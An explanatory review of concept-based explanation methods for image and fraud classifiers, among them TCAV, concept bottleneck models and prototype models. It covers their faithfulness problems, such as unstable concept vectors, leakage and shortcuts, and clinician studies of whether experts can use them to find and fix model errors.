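# Do concept-based explanations help experts find and fix model errors?

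## What concept-based explanations are and what experts are asked to do with them

A concept-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's prediction using concepts, which are named properties that a specialist already recognises, such as a bone spur on an X-ray, an irregular border on a mole, or a malformed address on an online order. It reports which concepts the model detected in a case, or how strongly the model's output depends on them. Most of this work concerns neural networks, whose internal numbers mean nothing to a doctor. Researchers hope that specialists who can read the explanation will also see when the model is wrong and correct it.

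Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole and a model classifies the photograph as malignant. One version of the software overlays a heat map with a red patch on the left half of the lesion. Another version prints a list: blue-white veil, present; irregular streaks, present; typical pigment network, absent. Dermatologists have agreed definitions for all of these features, which *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) sets out. A blue-white veil is a shapeless bluish blotch under a whitish haze, and is a strong sign of melanoma. Irregular streaks are brown-black extensions scattered unevenly along the edge. A typical pigment network is a regular grid of pigmented lines, and normally indicates a harmless mole.

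If the dermatologist looks at the mole and finds no veil, she has a specific disagreement with the software. The red patch shows her only that something on the left mattered, and she has to guess what.

### Saliency maps

The heat map is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced a simple way to make one in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If a model's score for "malignant" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one for small changes to any one picture, and each pixel's weight is then the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The map plots the size of that derivative (for a colour picture, the largest of the values for red, green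 and blue), so a small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network and needs no labels beyond those used in training.

The map doesn't show which property mattered at the bright spot, because colour, texture and shape can all occupy the same pixels. Lucieri and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem with skin lesions, where the structures dermatologists look for overlap and spread over the whole lesion, unlike the headlights and tyres of a car. A map also covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know what a model does with melanomas in general has to go through many maps and form an impression.

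### TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. TCAV measures how sensitive a trained model's output for a given class is to a concept the user chooses, even if nobody had that concept in mind during training.

The user first collects a few dozen pictures of lesions with a "blue-white veil" and a batch without, and runs them all through the network. At a chosen layer, the network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its activations. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, but this example uses two. Suppose the veil pictures form a round cluster around the point (5, 4) and the other pictures form a similar cluster around (1, 1). A linear classifier separates the clusters with a straight line. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to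 this line, pointing towards the veil pictures. Here it runs 4 units along the first axis for every 3 along the second, so scaled to length one it is v = (0.8, 0.6).

The user then takes pictures from the class under study, here melanoma, and asks of each one how the melanoma score would change if its activations moved a tiny step along v. That rate of change is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

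Here a(x) stands for the activations of picture x, and h for the remainder of the network, which turns activations into a melanoma score. Because h is not linear, its gradient differs from picture to picture. With five invented melanoma pictures:

| Picture | Gradient of the melanoma score | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | yes |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | yes |
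| C | (−1, 1) | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | yes |
| E | (3, −2) | 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 | yes |

The TCAV score is the share of the class for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV score = (number of pictures in the class with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of pictures in the class)

Four out of five gives 0.8. Only the sign matters, so pictures A and B count equally, even though a step towards "veil" changes A's score eleven times as much as B's.

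Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both sets are random, and a meaningless vector still produces a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random pictures on the "without" side each time, and keep the concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. Lucieri and colleagues adapted the method to skin lesions. They took their examples from two sets of annotated lesion photographs, computed each concept vector 20 times on different samples, and compared the resulting scores with those of 50 vectors that they had trained on random labels.

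A TCAV score of 0.8 for "blue-white veil" describes melanoma pictures as a group. It doesn't show whether this patient's mole has a veil, or whether the network detected one. Even S(x) for the dermatologist's own picture gives only the direction in which more "veil" would push the network's melanoma score. *MelanomaNet* (2025) describes a skin lesion classifier that provides both a heat map and TCAV scores for asymmetry, irregular border, multiple colours and large diameter. Users of such a tool have to keep in mind that the TCAV scores measure how concepts influence the classifier's output. The list of detected concepts in the opening case comes from a different kind of model.

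### Concept bottleneck models and prototype models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has the concepts built in. The name and the general recipe come from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who acknowledge older two-stage models for recognising faces and animals. The prediction is

y = f(g(x))

where g takes the input x and predicts a value for each concept, and f computes the answer y from those values and from nothing else. Suppose g gives a mole 0.9 for blue-white veil, 0.2 for irregular streaks and 0.1 for typical pigment network, and f is the sum

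3 × veil + 2 × streaks − 2 × network − 1

with any result above zero counting as malignant. The mole scores 2.7 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.9, and the model's answer is malignant. If the dermatologist sees that the "veil" is only glare from the lamp, she can set that value to 0. The sum drops to −0.8 and the answer becomes benign. Replacing a predicted concept value in this way is a concept correction (most papers call it an intervention).

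f must get its information about the picture only through the concepts. Many models instead output concepts alongside their answer, using the same network for both. Koh and colleagues note that editing these concepts does not change the answer, because the model does not use them to compute it.

To train a CBM, developers need examples labelled with concepts as well as final answers. Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays and bird photographs. Each X-ray was labelled with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a four-level arthritis grade. The bird photographs were labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and one of 200 species. The best CBMs lost little or no accuracy compared with ordinary networks. On the X-rays, their typical error was slightly smaller (0.418 of a grade against 0.441). On the photographs, the best CBM misidentified 19.9%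 of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

TCAV is applied to an existing model, while a CBM is a new model that developers must build around a chosen set of concepts. TCAV therefore works on a network that a hospital already runs, and users can add new concepts at any time, but the network may never have learned those concepts cleanly. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, which are much like TCAV's linear classifiers, to read the knee concepts out of an ordinary network. The probes had an average error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the CBMs. Even a good probe doesn't give users a concept value they can edit. A CBM does, but only for the concepts that its developers included.

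Those concepts do not always come from experts. *SketchXplain* (2026) describes a skin lesion CBM built on the ABCD criteria that dermatologists use for melanoma (asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation and diameter). The data had no labels for these criteria, so the developers estimated them with simple image measurements, such as the length of the lesion's outline as a stand-in for an irregular border. A dermatologist may mean something else by "irregular border". *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers, describes two other ways to avoid the labelling. Some developers have a pretrained vision-language model, which links pictures to text, supply the concept labels. Others let an algorithm find recurring patterns in the data and name them afterwards. These methods make CBMs far less work to build, but a concept's name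 may then be a poorer match for what the model computes. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CBM can score well on both its concepts and its answers while the concept scores depend on the wrong part of the picture.

Prototype models are closely related, but they compare parts of the input with stored examples instead of predicting named properties. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built one for birds, with ten stored patches from training photographs for each species. For a new photograph, the network measures how closely any part of it resembles each patch, then adds up the weighted similarities. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.95 for similarity to a stored clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.45 for a Brewer's sparrow's head. The user sees both pictures side by side and has to work out how they are alike, whereas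 a CBM would name the property, correctly or not. But developers of a prototype model need only species labels, not annotations of parts.

### Four jobs for the expert

The idea that experts could use concepts to repair models goes back at least to a short passage near the end of Kim and colleagues' paper. They applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4, and asked one doctor about the results. For mild disease, grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. This was consistent with a known error, as the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor said she would like to make the model give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. Kim and colleagues concluded that TCAV may help experts "interpret and fix model errors".

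The passage is suggestive, but it reports only one doctor's remark. Nobody in the study changed the network or tested whether putting less weight on aneurysms would have stopped the over-grading, and TCAV provides no way to make that change. "Interpret and fix" might also mean any of four different tasks for an expert, which people who write about these tools often treat as one.

**Noticing that one prediction is wrong.** The dermatologist sees one mole and the model's label for it, and must decide whether to accept the label. She may well spot an error just by looking at the mole. An explanation helps if she rejects more of the model's wrong answers with it than with the label alone, without also rejecting more of the right ones.

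**Correcting that case.** With a CBM, this means finding the concept value that is off and changing it. An expert can manage this without having noticed that the answer was wrong: Koh and colleagues observe that a person may find it easier to say what colour a wing is than to name the species. The reverse also happens. Suppose that the retinopathy network were a CBM, and that an eye really did have the aneurysms. Every concept value would then be correct, and the grade would still be too high, because the fault lies in how f weighs the concepts. The doctor would know that the grade was wrong and find nothing in the list to correct. (The evidence that corrections help was at first a simulation, in which Koh and colleagues fed in the recorded true values and no person took part.)

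**Discovering a flaw that many cases share.** Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a trained model for knee arthritis, ready for use in a hospital. The engineer does not know that the model depends on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on the task. Checking cases one at a time may never reveal it, because the model's answers are right wherever the tag and the disease go together. TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if somebody thinks to test for one. A CBM with ten clinical concepts does not include the tag among them, but the tag may still affect its score for "bone spur".

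**Removing the flaw from the model.** Correcting a concept's value in one case does not change the model. If lamp glare produces a false veil and the dermatologist sets the value to 0, the model will make the same mistake for the next patient whose mole catches the light. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) start from this problem in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. In their method, the expert removes unwanted concepts from the model, and the model is then retrained. Removal alone is not enough, for two reasons. Other concepts may carry some of the same information, so a model that classifies birds could still use the background of a photograph after the background concept is removed. Or the model may have relied so heavily on the unwanted concept that it predicts poorly without it.

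Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others. The retinopathy doctor saw a plausible cause for a shared flaw but had no way to act on it. A dermatologist could keep correcting veils the model wrongly detected without suspecting that the lamp was causing the errors. Retraining a model can also remove a shortcut without helping doctors spot the errors that remain.

The jobs also need different experiments. To test noticing, a researcher needs participants who see some wrong predictions and a comparison group that sees only the label. To test discovery, the researcher has to plant a flaw without telling participants, and also count false alarms on sound models. To test repair, the researcher needs cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A few studies do test some of these jobs separately. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*,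 Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) gave one group of lay people the model's label, a second group the label and the detected concepts, and a third group the ability to change those concepts as well. This design separates the value of reading concepts from the value of editing them. They also note that there are still few user studies of CBMs as decision aids.

### Who the experts are

The term "expert" covers people with different kinds of knowledge. Clinicians know what a veil or a bone spur looks like and what it implies for the patient, but they do not usually know how the training pictures were collected or which hospital put tags on its X-rays. Lucieri and colleagues note that doctors also differ notably over diagnoses and over which concepts a lesion shows, partly because the definitions leave room for interpretation. This disagreement matters for correction, where someone has to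 supply the "true" value of a concept. In the knee data of Koh and colleagues, that value came mostly from a single radiologist.

Fraud analysts review payments that a model has flagged. At the online retailer described in *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), the system automatically accepts the safest transactions and rejects the riskiest, and analysts review the uncertain ones. Balayan and colleagues think common explanation methods such as SHAP, which scores each input feature's contribution to the result, suit data scientists better than analysts. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) makes the same point more cautiously. A little evidence supports it. According to *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), an earlier user study by the same researchers suggested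 that SHAP explanations alone did not improve experts' decisions about alerts.

Balayan and colleagues therefore built a network that works much like a CBM, using concepts that analysts helped write. "Suspicious billing shipping", for example, groups malformed names with malformed addresses. An analyst's concept, unlike a dermatologist's, is a pattern across the fields of a record and a pointer to where to look next. Fraud also changes over time, so a list of concepts that covered last year's cases may miss this year's.

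Model developers are also experts, but in the model rather than its subject. The engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' example can search the training data, run TCAV on any concept and retrain the network, but these tools don't show whether a mark on an X-ray has medical meaning. Adebayo and colleagues say that judging a signal spurious requires domain knowledge. The radiologist has that knowledge, but she works from finished predictions and probably cannot retrain the model. Clinicians and analysts are therefore better placed to notice and correct errors in single cases. Finding and removing a flaw shared across cases will often require both kinds of expert, and a way for the domain expert to tell the developer what she has seen.

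## Checking that a concept explanation describes the model correctly

Suppose the software gives a blue-white veil as the reason for a melanoma label, but the model is responding to a ruler in the photograph. The dermatologist looks for a veil, finds one and accepts the label. Even a careful check teaches her nothing about the model because the explanation lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. Developers can find many such faults before anyone uses the tool.

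### Concept vectors

A TCAV user names each concept vector after the example pictures she collected, but the procedure doesn't check that the name fits. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three properties of these vectors that can make the name misleading. For some tests they generated Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes. They wrote the rule for each class themselves, so they knew which concepts an accurate model had to use.

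The user has to choose a layer of the network, and the same concept gets a different vector at each one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors at two layers can have the same effect only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic function whose period is the first vector. A trained network is unlikely to meet that condition. In Elements, the TCAV score for "cross" on the class "solid red squares" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at both. The layers split evenly for only 5.5% of the scores in Elements and 2.1% in a network trained on ordinary photographs, but at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively.

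A vector can also represent more than one concept, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In the invented two-number layer used earlier to explain TCAV, the veil vector was (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that veils and irregular streaks usually occur together in the example pictures, and that the streaks vector is (0.6, 0.8). Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). For these two vectors it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For the same five melanoma pictures, the streaks vector gives S(x) values of 2.0, −0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2. Four of the five are positive, so streaks get a TCAV score of 0.8, the same as veils. Both concepts could get this score even if the network responded only to veils.

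Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained a network on pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes, then ran TCAV on the class "striped triangles". The class does not depend on colour, and the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures of it, so it probably did not use red. TCAV still gave "red" a high score. When they trained the network on pictures without the link between red and triangles, "red" did not get a high score.

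The vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the examples. If the stripes are on the left in every example, the vector represents "stripes on the left". In a convolutional network, a common type for images, the activations form a grid that roughly matches the picture's layout, so a developer can plot the vector's length at each grid position to see which regions it depends on.

The melanoma example from the same paper shows that a bad set of vectors can produce convincing scores. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and built vectors for 12 clinical concepts, using 70 pictures for each. They added rulers, dark corners and dark borders as possible shortcuts. Irregular and atypical features had high TCAV scores for malignancy at several layers, as a dermatologist would expect, and the shortcuts often had no significant effect.

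Yet the clinical vectors barely detected their concepts. With random pictures as the "without" examples, their accuracy was 50–65%, where guessing gives 50%. It rose to 60–75% when the "without" pictures were ones that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, but then vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had zero or negative similarity with every other concept's vector except that of "irregular vascular structures". Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared "without" pictures caused this, in which case both vectors may represent little more than the presence of visible vessels. They conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can produce meaningful scores. The ruler vector was accurate, but its score was positive at one layer and negative at another, so they could not tell whether rulers affected the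 diagnosis.

A doctor who saw only the TCAV scores would have had no reason to doubt them. Nicolson and colleagues still think concept vectors are worth using, but they list several medical studies that could have benefited from these checks, including Lucieri and colleagues' work on skin lesions. High accuracy would not have been enough to validate the vectors either, since *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that vectors deliberately built to exploit spurious correlations were almost as accurate as ordinary ones.

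### Example pictures and the list of concepts

The melanoma vectors changed when the "without" pictures changed. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) swapped the whole collection of examples. They used two collections of pictures with labelled objects to explain the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One simple method predicts the network's output from the objects in a picture. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, but by plaything and road with the second.

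TCAV's vectors were no more stable. Across 32 concepts, the vectors learned from the two collections for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, close to what unrelated directions would have, even though both vectors usually detected the concept well. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the collections differ, with dogs, for example, appearing in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend using example pictures that resemble the model's training data. For a hospital, that would mean labeling pictures from its own cameras and patients.

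They also found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a scale where 100% is perfect detection, the median score was 7.6% for the objects and 37.5% for the scenes. For the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, the median was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding the toilet. This evidence is only suggestive, because several weak cues together can identify a class better than any one of them.

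The length of the concept list matters to readers. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 lay people online. Most had to mark which concepts were in each picture and then choose the model's answer from four options. A comparison group saw example pictures instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses of the model's answer |
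|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not asked | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest an upper limit of 32 concepts, based mostly on a separate question about preferences, in which 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. However, participants' recognition of concepts was already falling at 16. Dermatologists who know a dozen lesion features by heart may cope better than lay people did with household objects, but nobody should assume that they will check all 112 entries in a list like the one for birds.

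### Leakage

A CBM's answer depends on its concept scores, so there is little doubt that the model uses the concepts. But there may also be leakage, where the scores pass on information about the answer that isn't part of the concepts' stated meaning.

Take a model with two concepts, veil and streaks, and suppose that a mole is malignant if it has either. Here are two possible sets of veil scores for the same four moles:

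| Mole | Veil | Streaks | Diagnosis | Clean veil score | Leaky veil score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | benign | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | no | yes | malignant | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 3 | yes | no | malignant | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | yes | yes | malignant | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both columns are right about the veil in all four moles, so both would pass an accuracy check. With a cut-off of 0.2, the leaky column also gives the diagnosis without the streaks score, so it is a malignancy score labelled "veil". If the model has learned to use it that way, then when the dermatologist sees no veil in mole 2, agrees with the "no" on her screen and sets the score to 0, the answer wrongly changes to benign. She only confirmed what the model had already reported.

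Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained CBMs on an either-or rule like this one. Training minimised

λ × (concept error) + (answer error)

so a small λ makes concept errors cheap. At λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept. To quantify this, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score is

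CTL = [I(concept score; answer) − I(true concept; answer)] ÷ H(answer)

where H is the total uncertainty about the answer. They set the result to 0 if it is negative. If the four moles are equally common, H is 0.81 bits. The true veil value supplies 0.31 of these and the leaky score supplies all 0.81, which gives a CTL of 0.62. The clean score has a CTL of 0.

Leakage can arise even if the concept detector never sees the answers during training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so it could not indicate whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the detector's two scores classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with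 50% for guessing. Even a low score for "4" reflects how much a digit looks like a 4, which varies from digit to digit.

Parisini and colleagues want developers to design models so that they don't leak. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the "tumour grade" score, a clinician cannot follow its reasoning, and correcting the grade changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. Ordinary metrics can miss this. In one test on artificial images, two CBMs predicted every concept and answer correctly. When Parisini and colleagues supplied the true concept values, one kept its accuracy, but the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points below the best achievable with those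 values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that newer designs, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, may leak more than the original CBMs.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), a position paper, argues that developers should keep some leakage because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list performs badly. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a strict CBM identified species with 47.61% accuracy. A hybrid with 500 extra unlabelled activations reached 73.31%, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the strict model's. For each species, the two models' five largest weights had an average of 4.31 entries in common, nearly as many as for two strict CBMs trained from different starting points (4.45).

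Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" under two conditions. The extra activations must contain any information about the answer that the concepts lack (sufficiency), and the information about each concept must stay in the part that a correction changes (localisation). Developers can encourage both by penalising wrong answers during training when the model receives all the true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can spoil corrections in badly trained models, and that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, construct cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, yet supplying the true concepts raises the average error by an arbitrarily large amount. Correcting only some of the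 concepts can also do harm.

The defence is persuasive if the goal is an accurate model that accepts corrections, but weaker if an expert wants to find errors. The hybrid's extra 26 percentage points came from activations that have no names, and if one of them responded to a hospital tag, the list of 22 concepts would not reveal it. The shared top-five weights don't rule this out, because hundreds of smaller weights can add up. Espinosa Zarlenga regards shortcuts as a legitimate worry, but one that affects all neural networks. That is true, but many people choose a CBM because they hope it will let them see shortcuts.

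### Right answers from wrong concepts

Even without leakage, a model can reach the right answer from wrong concepts. A dermatologist who sees that the model has reported a "veil" that isn't there has a reason to reject its melanoma label, even when the label is correct. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on five kinds of medical image: retinal photographs, breast ultrasound, skin lesions, knee X-rays and blood smears. They focused on models that look up one concept at a time and stop when the diagnosis is clear enough. With the strongest existing method, 27.07% of correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrongly predicted concept. For a plain CBM, the figure was about 46%, counting only its most heavily weighted concepts.

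Their own method, ReCAP, reduced the share of concept lists containing an error from 27% to 9.6%. Its concept detector can abstain when its confidence is low. At each step, ReCAP looks up the concept predicted to best separate cases with different diagnoses, and at the end it drops any concept whose removal leaves the diagnosis practically unchanged. The resulting lists average 2.02 concepts, against 4.71 for the strongest existing method. If errors were independent and equally common for all concepts, shortening the lists would by itself reduce the share with an error from 27% to about 13%. Brevity therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement, and better choice of concepts for the rest. On the blood smears, ReCAP also did well when list length was held fixed. It kept more than 90% of its lists free of errors at every length from 2 to 10 concepts, while the other methods generally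 got worse as the lists grew.

The 9.6% covers correct diagnoses, but an expert looking for errors needs to know about incorrect ones, for which the knee X-ray results allow a rough estimate. ReCAP graded 74.83% of cases correctly, and 90.42% of all its lists contained no wrong concept. So about 25% of grades were wrong, but less than 10% of lists contained a wrong concept. For at least three in five wrong grades, then, every listed concept was right, and a radiologist checking the list would have found nothing to correct. No clinicians took part in the study, so how they would react to such lists is unknown.

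### Benchmarks with a known rule

When a concept bottleneck model (CBM) fails on real data, it is hard to tell whether the model or the concept labels caused the failure. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on CBMs and found that 72 used the same set of bird photographs, whose concept labels contain mistakes and gaps. They therefore generated pictures of two kinds of cartoon robot, "Glorps" and "Drents", which differ according to a known rule about body parts such as feet and knees.

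An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A CBM with exactly the concepts in the rule began at 84.5% and rose to 92.0% after oracle correction (simulated correction with the true concept values). Skirzyński and colleagues then built a more realistic concept list from a limited sample of robots. The list covered six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had other types. Even with every listed concept corrected, the CBM reached only 85.7%. Three more elaborate designs, which let information beyond the concepts reach the classifier (leakage), did not beat the ordinary network either. One of them had encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a classifier trained on familiar feet could not use reliably, so leakage doesn't automatically make up for a missing concept.

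The benchmark also showed a danger of labelling concepts automatically. When the labels came from a vision-language model, giving the CBM the true value of every concept lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues then gave the model its own concept scores, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept counts as present or absent, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so the model must have relied on information in the decimals. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as information about the answer that the scores contain beyond the yes-or-no values, which matches this result. The same drop in accuracy appeared on two real datasets.

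Well-meant expert advice can also make a model harder to correct. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a rule that having knees must never count against one of the two types, which a practitioner might find reasonable because both types can have knees. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. But because the true weight on knees was negative, the rule forced the model's weight to zero, and correcting the knees concept no longer changed the answer. The gain from correcting all concepts shrank from about 8 percentage points to 1 or 2.

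In a second benchmark, models check Sudoku grids using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A grid is valid only if all 27 hold. If each detector errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of grids will have at least one detection error. At 3%, the share rises to 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a jump of about this size when they lowered the image resolution, although each detector became only a few percentage points less accurate.

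### Checks to run before anyone uses the tool

Checks on concept vectors need only the network and some labelled example images. Checks on a CBM also need a test set in which experts have recorded the true concepts.

| Method | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Build each vector at several layers | The direction of the influence changes |
| TCAV | Compare the vectors for related and opposite concepts | Opposites are alike |
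| TCAV | Rebuild the vectors from other example pictures, including flipped copies | The scores change |
| CBM | Round the concept scores to 0 or 1 | The answers get worse |
| CBM | Supply all the true concept values | The answers get worse |
| CBM | Count right answers with a wrong concept | Experts will often have cause to reject a right answer |
| CBM | Count wrong answers with no wrong concept | Experts will often have nothing to find |

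Parisini and colleagues point out that if a CBM's answers get worse when it is given the true concept values, it must have leaked, but it may still leak if they improve. If the model fails this test, developers can raise λ, which reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Above a λ of about 10, the model may learn the answers poorly. More drastically, developers can pass only yes-or-no concept values to the final step. Parisini and colleagues hold that this rules out leakage if the concept detector and the final step are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about the data.

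## Judging a single prediction with a concept explanation

A tool can pass all of these checks and still not help a dermatologist decide whether to accept its label. Several research groups have studied clinicians in roughly this position, giving them an explanation they could read but not edit.

The results are easy to overrate, because "clinicians benefited from explainable AI" can mean that they liked the explanation, that they made better decisions with the AI than without it, or that they made better decisions with the prediction and explanation than with the prediction alone. Only the third result is evidence that the explanation helps, since the prediction alone might account for the whole improvement in the second. Testing for the third requires a label-only condition, in which people see the prediction without an explanation.

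### What clinicians say they find useful

Clinicians use ultrasound late in pregnancy to check how well a fetus is growing, and poor images make their estimates of birth weight less accurate. Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, built a kind of CBM that judges whether an image of the head, abdomen or thigh bone meets the official standard. The model outlines the anatomical landmarks, then scores properties such as symmetry, magnification and how clearly the ends of the thigh bone show, and bases its judgment on these scores.

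Forty-six clinicians from six hospitals each rated the outlines and the concept scores separately for 12 pictures. They found the outlines useful in 72.4% of ratings and the concept scores in 75.0%. Fetal medicine specialists and sonographers found the scores useful most often (80.1%) and trainees least often (66.7%), although trainees presumably have the most to learn from feedback on their pictures. Clinicians also tended to find the feedback less useful for poor pictures, where they would need it.

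The study had no comparison arm. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the feedback led to better scans, so the 75% measures approval. It also doesn't show that the clinicians could tell good concept scores from bad ones. In a separate step, two experts checked 120 pictures and agreed with the model's concept scores in only 74.2% of cases. Nobody asked the 46 clinicians to look for such errors.

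Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, sent five experienced gastroenterologists a questionnaire showing several ways of explaining a network that sorts endoscopy pictures into normal and abnormal. They largely disagreed about which they preferred. One preferred ordinary saliency maps, another a chart linking typical cases to the patterns the network had learned, and a third would choose between two kinds of heat map depending on the task. The fourth wanted a combination of methods, and the fifth wanted no explanations during a procedure. They weren't asked to make any diagnoses, so the study can't show whether any of these explanations would have changed a decision.

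The study by Storås and colleagues shows that doctors can approve of an explanation that misrepresents the network. The TCAV scores indicated that polyps had a significant influence on the network's output and instruments did not. Three of the five doctors viewed the scores favorably, and the scores matched what a doctor would expect, since instruments appear in pictures of both healthy and diseased tissue. But when Storås and colleagues cut instruments out of some pictures and pasted them into others, the network's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal pictures and rose slightly on normal ones. The network had apparently learned to treat an instrument as a sign of health, which the TCAV scores did not show.

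Another method, concept relevance propagation, had revealed the problem. It draws a separate heat map for each internal unit of the network that seems to represent a concept, and its maps showed that "instrument" counted in favour of "normal". Three of the five doctors had a negative impression of this method, and several thought it offered too much information for clinical use. Five doctors are too few to generalise from, but a developer who followed the majority would have chosen the method that missed the shortcut over this one.

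### Estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge a set of cases under controlled conditions. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the gestational age of fetuses from ultrasound pictures of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they had to estimate by eye. Nobody trains for that, so the participants were qualified professionals but not experts at this exact task.

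Each clinician judged 65 pictures three times, with at least a day between stages. At the first stage they saw only the picture. At the second they also saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks, and at the third an explanation was added.

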